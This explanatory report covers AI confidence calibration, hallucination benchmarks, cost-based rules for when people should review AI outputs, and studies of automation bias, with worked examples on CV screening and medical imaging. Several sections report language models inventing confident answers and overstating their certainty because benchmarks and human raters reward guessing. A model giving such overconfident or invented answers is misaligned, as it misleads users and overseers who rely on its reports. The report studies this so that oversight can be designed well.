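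Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. It could be 92% for the 95% of patients without a cataract and 52% for the 5% with one, and still average 90%. A clinic can fix this by running the procedure separately for patients with cataracts, provided it has enough graded photographs of them. It can't get the same guarantee for each individual patient, because Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input unless its sets are uselessly large.

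Finally, the guarantee doesn't hold if the cases change. If the clinic buys a new camera, the next patient's score is no longer equally likely to fall in each of the 500 places. The sets may grow, which would serve as a warning, but the mathematics doesn't ensure that they will.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Recent tests suggest that language models are still too confident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models' confidence exceeded their accuracy overall, especially on hard tasks. On the easiest tasks, the models were not confident enough. Models that reason before answering gave more finely graded estimates.

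ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model does best on average by stating its true probability of being right.

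Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a baseline of random answers with calibrated confidence. An overconfident model can easily do this, even if it is usually right. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.19, where lower is better. A model that is right on 75% of the questions and always states 100% scores 0.25. If it always stated 75% instead, it would score 0.19, the same as the random guesser, despite being right three times as often. Because the Brier score rewards low confidence in wrong answers, it has to be read alongside accuracy.

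Older results were more favourable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The form of the question probably explains part of the difference, since the probability a model assigns to a single answer letter is a much more direct measure than a percentage it writes out. An overseer who reads that a model is "well calibrated" needs to know which kind of confidence was tested and on what questions.

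### Why models guess

A model that lacks an answer can say so, but models often invent a plausible one instead, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of a model's development.

The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. They prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should be wrong on at least about a fifth of questions about birthdays.

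Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests don't reward that answer. They give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Developers who choose models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

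Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks award points, since adding a few tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in all the others. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

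points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, with t at 75% it costs 3, and with t at 90% it costs 9.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward by inventing an answer than by admitting it doesn't know.

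*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know". If that reply doesn't count, a program could avoid hallucination entirely. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else, though few people would find it useful.

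In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to use ordinary language unless the user wants a number. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

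These documents describe aims, so they aren't evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI's ranking also doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. It places "no answer" above a wrong answer and below a right one, which is consistent with a confidence threshold of 20% or 95%, and a nurse and a quiz player would want different thresholds.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it gives models difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and allows them to decline. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. These are the firm's figures from October and November 2026.

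| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The 59% is GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, but it would be useless.

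An overseer looking at an answer would want to know how often the model is right when it does answer. Artificial Analysis reports enough to calculate this for some models. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 had 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy of any model, 68%, which implies that it answered 22% of questions wrongly and that about 76% of the answers it gave were right.

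| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 93% |

Of the three models, the one that answered the most questions correctly gave the least trustworthy answers, but this isn't always the case. A model that is right on 95% of questions and guesses on 59% of the rest gives answers that are right 97% of the time, a higher share than Carbon's. To judge how likely a given answer is to be right, the overseer needs the model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate.

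The rate is also weak evidence about how well a model summarizes a contract it has in front of it, because the rate comes from questions that were chosen to be hard and that test recall. It doesn't measure calibration either, because the models choose whether to answer but don't state a probability. And users sometimes want a guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives the example of writing new software, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

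Guessing can change quickly from one model to the next. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first for accuracy but measured its guessing rate at 88%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's models at maximum effort fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. In November, the rate at maximum effort was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis had removed the test's easiest questions since September, which may explain part of the increase. Still, it seems clear that developers can greatly reduce guessing when they try, and that an overseer shouldn't assume a new version guesses as rarely as the old one.

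Other tests use the name "hallucination rate" for different things. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%, according to Fortune (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the models customers would get perform. Even Astra's higher figure is less than a tenth of the 51% that Artificial Analysis found, so the two tests cannot be measuring the same thing. Neither can replace a test on the organisation's own questions.

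### What readers make of confident wording

Even a model with good internal probabilities can mislead, because most users see only its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people multiple-choice and short-answer questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these judgments with the model's internal confidence.

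People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the readers' confidence and the model's the calibration gap. An account of the study from Steyvers's university, UC Irvine (2025), also describes a discrimination gap. The model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers could, but the explanations did not convey that information.

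Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers any more accurate. An overseer can't correct for this by reading more carefully, since a long wrong explanation gives a careful reader more to agree with. (Whether explanations help reviewers to find errors is a separate question.)

Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, adding phrases of doubt where the probability was low, and both gaps narrowed. The models were older than today's, but readers' habits have probably changed less. The fix also depends on the internal confidence being a good guide to whether the answer is correct. If that confidence is nearly always close to the maximum, an organisation that uses it to decide when to add "I am sure" will make the problem worse.

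### Does confidence hold only inside the validated scope?

The evidence mostly supports the common advice to trust a system's confidence only inside its validated scope. However, being inside that scope doesn't guarantee that the confidence is reliable, and confidence can still be somewhat informative outside it.

High confidence may mean very little for inputs outside the system's scope. A simple classifier draws a boundary between two categories in its training data, and its confidence rises as inputs move away from that boundary. An input can be far from the boundary because it is a clear case or because it is unlike anything in the training data, and the confidence is high either way. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating confidence on increasingly altered data. Every method's estimates got worse as the changes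 grew, and good calibration on the original data did not ensure good calibration on the altered data.

Even within the system's scope, its stated confidence can become inaccurate when the mix of cases changes. For the retinal screening tool, the correct confidence for a positive result fell from 67% to 15% in the clinic where the disease was rarer. A tool that still reports 67% there is wrong by 52 points, even if every photograph looks ordinary and fits the scope statement. The results on difficulty in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* suggest a similar problem for language models. If a model's confidence is too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones, a test with an even mix can show good calibration overall. The model will still be overconfident when an organisation uses it mainly on hard tasks.

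The employer's test on 200 CVs shows roughly how often the system's answers are wrong. It tests the stated confidence only if the employer also records the confidence figures and compares them with the errors. High figures take many cases to check. By the 3/n rule, confirming "99%" takes about 300 answers given that figure, all of them correct.

Rewording the question is a useful check that needs no grading. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that confidence estimates should be tested under changes in language as well as for calibration. Suppose a recruiter asks the system whether a CV "shows" two years of payroll work, then whether it "contains evidence of" two years. If the confidence drops from 95% to 60%, the figure depends partly on the phrasing, and the recruiter should give it little weight.

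Low confidence is safer to use than high confidence, even on unfamiliar inputs. If the confidence figure turns out to be meaningless, an overseer who checked an output because of low confidence has only done an unnecessary check, while one who skipped a check because of high confidence may have let a wrong output through. An overseer can therefore reasonably treat low confidence as a warning on any input, but rely on high confidence only where someone has compared the system's stated confidence with the right answers on similar cases, in similar proportions.

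## When should an output be acted on directly, and when reviewed first?

A local test or a calibrated confidence figure gives the overseer a rough idea of how likely an output is to be wrong. Whether a check is worth doing also depends on how much harm an error would do and what share of errors the check would catch.

### The review threshold

The employer that tested a language model on payroll CVs has to decide whether to have a recruiter check each "no" (an answer that the CV doesn't show two years of payroll work) before rejecting the applicant. The values in this table are invented.

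| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the output is wrong | Varies |
| L | Loss if the employer uses a wrong output | $2,000, for turning away a qualified applicant |
| C | Cost of a review, including the delay | $10 |
| d | Catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that review finds and corrects | 0.7 |
| f | Chance that review overturns a right output | 0.02 |
| M | Loss when it does | $500, for interviewing an unqualified applicant |

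If the employer acts on the output directly, its expected loss is pL. If a recruiter reviews the output first, the employer always pays C. It also loses L when the output is wrong and the recruiter misses the error, and M when the recruiter overturns a right output. The expected loss is then

C + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fM.

Review pays when this is less than pL. Moving every term that contains p to one side gives

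p > (C + fM) ÷ (dL + fM).

With the values in the table, the threshold is 20 ÷ 1,410, or about 1.4%. If the recruiter catches only 30% of the errors, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 610, or about 3.3%.

In the test on 200 CVs, the model answered "no" 154 times and was wrong five of those times, or 3.2%. Acting directly on a "no" therefore costs about $65 on average. Having a recruiter who catches 70% of errors review it first lowers this to about $39, including the cost of the review. With a recruiter who catches only 30%, the total stays at about $65, so the review saves almost nothing. A worse reviewer should therefore check fewer outputs, but the errors still do as much harm, so the employer would do better to improve the review than to drop it.

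For a "yes", L and M swap values, because a wrong "yes" costs $500 and a wrongly overturned "yes" costs $2,000. The threshold becomes 50 ÷ 390, or about 13%. The model was wrong on one of its 46 "yes" answers, or 2.2%, which is below the threshold. On these figures, a recruiter should check the rejections and let the other applicants through.

The size of L depends on whose losses it includes. An employer that counts only its own losses will set L too low and review too few outputs, because a qualified applicant who is turned away loses something too.

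### Chow's rule and withheld outputs

With a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0), the threshold falls to C ÷ L, which is 0.5% for a "no". This is the rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the usual notation, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and the system answers only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the system never rejects anything if c is above 0.5.

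Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how many cases the system rejects at each threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 2% to 3% lets another 1,000 outputs through. Each has a 2% to 3% chance of being wrong, so about 25 of them will be. An engineer can add up the expected errors from each such step to estimate the error rate without grading any cases, but only if the system's probabilities are accurate.

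The rule requires only that rejected cases cost the same on average, whatever the system would have answered, so the reviewer doesn't have to be perfect. This condition also holds for a third option besides direct action and review, in which the system withholds its output and a person decides afresh. Suppose a fresh decision takes $40 of a recruiter's time and the recruiter's mistakes cost another $40 on average, for a total of $80. The cheapest option for a "no" then depends on p as follows.

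| Cheapest option | If review catches 70% of errors | If review catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | p below 1.4% | p below 3.3% |
| Show the output to a reviewer | 1.4% to 10.2% | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| Withhold it and decide afresh | p above 10.2% | p above 4.3% |

If reviewers tend to accept whatever they see, showing them the output is almost never the best choice. The employer should either trust the output or withhold it from them.

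### Risk and coverage

In selective prediction, a system withholds its less reliable outputs. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every confidence threshold. This invented example has 1,000 outputs, sorted by confidence.

| Confidence | Outputs | Errors | Error rate in this band | Coverage if the system answers this band and those above | Risk at that coverage |
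|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 100 | 3 | 3% | 90% | 0.8% |
| Low | 100 | 23 | 23% | 100% | 3% |

An overseer has to compare the review threshold with the error rate of the outputs at the margin, which the curve shows only indirectly. The risk at 90% coverage is 0.8%, but that is an average over all the outputs covered. Those in the medium band are wrong 3% of the time, so an overseer with a review threshold of 1.4% should check each of them rather than settle on 90% coverage.

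Researchers compare methods by the area under the curve, where smaller is better. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues combine several image classifiers and train a small network to predict when the combined answer will be wrong, based on the classifiers' confidence and disagreement. Across twelve sets of medical images, they report an area 68% smaller on average than that of a standard confidence threshold.

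The gains look more modest at a particular withholding rate. In a test on head scans for bleeding, the combined classifiers were right on 86.7% of images when they answered every one. The new method withheld 6.7% of the images and raised accuracy on the rest to 92.9%. Another method reached 100% but withheld 56.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 30 images, so the 100% would rest on 13 right answers. Nguyen Hong and colleagues had aimed for 99% accuracy with 5% of images withheld, but no withholding rate met that target on these scans.

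### Who would do better on this case?

A confidence threshold is based only on how sure the algorithm is, not on whether a doctor would do better. If both are likely to misread a blurred scan, sending it to the doctor gains little. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) considers how to divide medical images between an algorithm and doctors, and its ideal ranking is based on how much the algorithm's chance of error exceeds the doctor's. Suppose the algorithm has a 30% chance of being wrong about one image and the doctor 28%, while for a second image the figures are 10% and 2%. The algorithm is less sure about the first image, but the doctor's review reduces the chance of error four times as much on the second, by 8 percentage points instead of 2.

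Nobody knows these chances for each image, so developers estimate them from past cases. In "learning to defer", they use records of how well people did on such cases to train the model together with the rule that hands cases to people. Training can then focus on the cases the model will keep. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) does this with a cap on the share of cases that people handle. On hate-speech examples, the learned rule gave people almost every case when the cap allowed it, which suggests that people were more accurate than the model throughout. On galaxy pictures, the rule kept some cases for the model even without a cap. Because such a rule is fitted to the people in the records, it may work less well for their replacements.

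People can also check only part of an output. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity, and had a language model assess all of them. A human opinion on one aspect is most useful when that aspect weighs heavily in the final decision and the model's assessment of it is very uncertain. On about 3,400 conference papers, this approach predicted the final scores about as well as full human review did, with 20% to 30% of the human input. The study treats the human assessments as correct.

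### The fact-checking experiment

These methods are used to decide which cases people should see. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also tested what people should see about each case, in an MIT-led experiment. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers then calibrated these estimates.

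In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. They improved accuracy a lot when the AI was unsure. When the probability was 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept the AI's answer. So in the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared designs in which people decided every case with designs in which the AI alone decided the cases it was confident about.

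| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

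People who saw the AI's probability did slightly worse than the AI alone, because they overrode too many of its confident answers. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people trusting their own information too much, and find little sign that they distrusted the AI. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than every other design and more than halved the time people spent. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's probability made no detectable difference.

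The cut-offs imply a far higher review threshold than in the CV example. At a probability of 69%, the AI had a 31% chance of being wrong, and human review only broke even. If we ignore review time and treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the threshold formula reduces to f ÷ (d + f). A threshold of 31% then means that people at that point were 45% as likely to overturn a right answer as to correct a wrong one, compared with 3% for the recruiter in the first example.

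The participants were members of the public doing a hard task quickly, and answering "true" every time would have been right 65.4% of the time. Specialists would probably add more, while better AI reduces how much people add. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best design would still send a substantial share of the cases to people, though a much smaller one than before, and would barely beat the AI alone. They based this estimate on the earlier participants' results, not a new experiment.

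### Irreversible harm and unknown error rates

The threshold formula uses averages, which suits an employer that handles thousands of CVs and can absorb a few mistakes. It works less well for rare disasters. If L were $2 million and the other values stayed the same, the threshold would be 0.0014%. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system's error rate was below that would take about 210,000 cases without an error, so in practice someone would have to review every output. Even then, a reviewer with a 70% catch rate would miss three in ten errors. The organisation may need a second, independent reviewer or have to do without the system.

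Whether a mistake can be undone also affects when the review has to happen. A shop can issue a refund at once and check it that evening, but deleting the only copy of a file has to be reviewed first. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long the action can still be reversed. If the wait is longer, the organisation has to add reviewers, send them fewer cases or block that kind of action. When nobody can respond in time, the framework requires the system to treat the action as refused. This is a good default where doing nothing is safe.

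Outside the validated scope, nobody knows p. If a CV arrives in a format the employer never tested, the model's chance of error could be 1%, as on the easiest CVs, or 40%. The formula uses only the average of the possibilities. If there is more than about a 1% chance that the true figure is 40%, the average exceeds 1.4% and review is worthwhile. An overseer with no evidence about an unfamiliar input can hardly be 99% sure that the model handles it well, so review is nearly always the right choice when L is large compared with C. The catch rate may also be lower than usual, because the reviewer has no experience of such inputs either, which is a reason to consider a fresh decision instead.

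### When reviewers run short of time

So far, C has been a fixed $10. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) splits the cost of sending a case to a person into a fixed charge and a delay cost that grows with the queue. The delay can grow very fast. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory, which for a team that works as a single unit gives

average wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v²) ÷ 2] × t.

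Here t is the average time per case, ρ is the share of time the team is busy, and v measures how much the time per case varies (its standard deviation divided by its average). A team that takes six minutes per case can handle ten an hour. If v is 1, the waits are as follows.

| Cases per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 114 minutes |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit |

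Going from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour adds 19% to the work and makes the wait almost five times as long. If the delay raises C from $10 to $50, the threshold for a "no" rises from 1.4% to 4.3%. Bartolucci and Vivo derive this result more generally, showing that as the queue grows, it becomes rational for reviewers to check fewer outputs and to check those less thoroughly.

Missed errors can later create extra work for the same people. Suppose checking an AI draft takes 5 minutes, one draft in ten contains an error that the check misses, and each missed error takes an hour to repair. Each task then takes an average of 11 minutes of human time. If people could have done the task themselves in 10 minutes, using the AI makes an overloaded team slower, however quickly it writes. Bartolucci and Vivo's argument is mathematical, and they have not fitted it to a real workplace.

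One way to limit the review queue is to make the system less cautious. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sends a case to a person unless the conformal prediction set contains exactly one answer. When reviewers reach their limit, the method raises the permitted error rate, which shrinks the sets and sends fewer cases to people. This keeps the queue finite but lowers the coverage guarantee, perhaps from 90% to 85%, so someone should decide in advance how low it may go.

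When reviewer time is fixed, the overseer should rank cases by the expected benefit of reviewing them. That benefit is p × d × L, before subtracting the cost of the review and the harm from wrongly overturned outputs.

| Output | p | L | d | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo caption in a staff newsletter | 40% | $50 | 0.7 | $14 |
| "No" for a CV too vague for anyone to judge | 30% | $2,000 | 0.05 | $30 |
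| "No" for a CV with unusual job titles | 5% | $2,000 | 0.7 | $70 |

Ranking by uncertainty alone would put the caption first and the CV with unusual titles last, the reverse of the correct order. If some reviews take longer than others, the overseer should divide the benefit of each review by the minutes it takes.

Reviewers also have to decide how long to check an output. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that every extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before and that some errors always remain. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of containing an error that would cost $2,000. Ten minutes of checking lowers the chance to 6%, twenty to 4% and thirty to 3%. The first ten minutes save $80 on average, the next ten save $40 and the last ten save $20. If ten minutes of the reviewer's time costs $30, the reviewer should stop after twenty minutes.

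### The San Francisco power cut

Queue calculations usually assume that cases arrive independently, but a single event can produce thousands of unusual inputs at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the reply.

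Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also confirms that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the slow replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. Requests began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

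Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and over 96% ended with the car resuming on its own. Even so, the stops caused problems for other people. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that staff or first responders had to retrieve cars at least 63 times and that an ambulance was delayed 40 minutes. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a city emergency worker spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders.

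Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That can be plenty if the cars need help at different times. As an invented example, suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes a worker one minute. Twenty workers can handle this easily, since only about 13 are busy at once. If an outage triples the requests, handling them takes 40 workers. With only 20, 300 requests are waiting after 15 minutes, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes in the road.

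Waymo says it adopted the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. Each check may well have made sense on its own, but waits had grown from a few seconds to many minutes, and standing still in a blocked intersection was no longer a safe default. It is harder to say whether the cars should have gone ahead without confirmation, because the 7,000 crossings probably include some that remote workers had approved, so they don't show how often an unapproved crossing would have gone wrong. Waymo could have avoided that choice by suspending the service sooner. Philip Koopman, an outside expert quoted in Fortune (2025), saw the episode as a failure of operational management and not of the cars' software.

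Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help from its cars. It can also mark a region as having a power outage, so that cars there ask for help less often. The alert is useful however well the cars drive, but asking less often is an improvement only if the cars handle traffic lights that are out well without help.

### Full verification in aviation

Review can replace evidence about the system only if it is much more thorough than a glance at the output. In a September paper on AI tools that approved aviation organisations use, EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Qualification is the formal process of showing that people can rely on a tool. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA says the tool should be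 qualified at a level that matches the risk.

Suppose a repair shop uses an AI program to look for cracks in photographs of engine blades. If an inspector examines every photograph without seeing the program's result, the shop may be able to use the program without formally qualifying it. If the inspector looks only at the photographs the program flags, nobody verifies its "no crack" results, which could put a damaged blade back into service. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors also falls well short of full verification. EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

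### When nobody knows the numbers

An overseer rarely knows the p, L or d that these calculations require. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and argues that these are impossible to have in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category of answer. The 2018 paper avoids specifying costs by limiting how many cases the system may reject. This is practical, but an organisation that decides to check 10% of its outputs has still made an implicit judgment about costs.

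The overseer often doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the system should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

The same goes for costs. Suppose the employer knows only that L is between $1,000 and $4,000, C between $5 and $20, and d between 0.5 and 0.8, with f and M as before. Across all combinations of these values, the threshold for a "no" ranges from 0.5% to 5.9%. Whatever the true values are, an error rate of 10% therefore calls for review and one of 0.2% does not. An error rate of 3% also calls for review unless at least two of the values are unfavourable, because changing L, C or d alone never raises the threshold above 2.8%.

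The wrong choice also costs little per output when p is close to the threshold. With the original values, an employer that skips review when p is one percentage point above the threshold loses about $14 per output. That is hardly worth investigating for a few hundred CVs, but for 10,000 it comes to about $141,000, which would pay for a careful measurement of how many errors the recruiters catch.

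## Does human review catch the errors?

The review threshold was based partly on an invented recruiter who catches 70% of a model's errors. In experiments, reviewers have often caught far fewer, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

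| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 27 radiologists gave the correct rating, on average, to about 27% of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion from the AI. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), corrected fewer than half.

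Some of the misses may have come from radiologists who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category. The study also compares mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

### Compared with working alone

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, did measure how people performed alone. They gave 259 clinicians from nine US states case files on hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was contributing, and chose treatments. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with help from a program that was right on 75% of its 135 predictions. The researchers focused mainly on 28 of those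 predictions, only 10% of which were right.

On those 28, clinicians were right 66% of the time when they worked alone and 56% of the time when they saw the program's prediction. On the other 107, where the program was right 91% of the time, its predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy from 80% to 85%.

Clinicians using the program did 29 points worse on cases where it was unreliable than on cases where it was reliable. Without any AI, they still did 14 points worse on the unreliable cases, because those cases were also harder for people. Some of the gap in the mammography study may have the same cause, although its suggestions did not come from a real AI, so the wrong ones were not necessarily attached to hard images.

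Automation bias lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points, but they would have got a third of these judgments wrong even without AI. More careful reviewing could prevent the 10-point drop. Reducing the remaining errors probably takes a better-qualified reviewer or more information about the patient. Training may also affect how far people follow wrong predictions. Accuracy fell from 72% to 51% among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and only from 65% to 59% among physicians, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

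### When the system withholds its output

About half of the clinicians used a version of the program with selective prediction, which replaced each of the 28 unreliable predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The program still displayed its other predictions, sometimes for the same patient. Before starting, these clinicians had to pass a check that they understood that the message did not imply any prediction.

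| On the 28 unreliable predictions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were right | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed as present | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment decisions that were right | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy. Compared with having no AI, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses but missed more real ones. The 18% relative rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. The 35% rise in missed treatments was statistically significant and matters more, because a patient with untreated pneumonia can quickly get worse.

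Jabbour and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Despite the check, clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent. The diagnoses still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily than the hidden one. And clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the program deferred, which may have changed how they reasoned.

A message about deferral can also help. Bondi, Koster and colleagues, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. All 80 photographs were ones that an AI model had been too unsure to decide, and the researchers chose them so that the model's best guess was wrong on half. They varied whether people saw that guess and whether people learned that the model had deferred. The table gives the share of photographs that people labelled correctly.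 (The two rounded figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Person not told about the deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Person told about the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. They doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other tasks.

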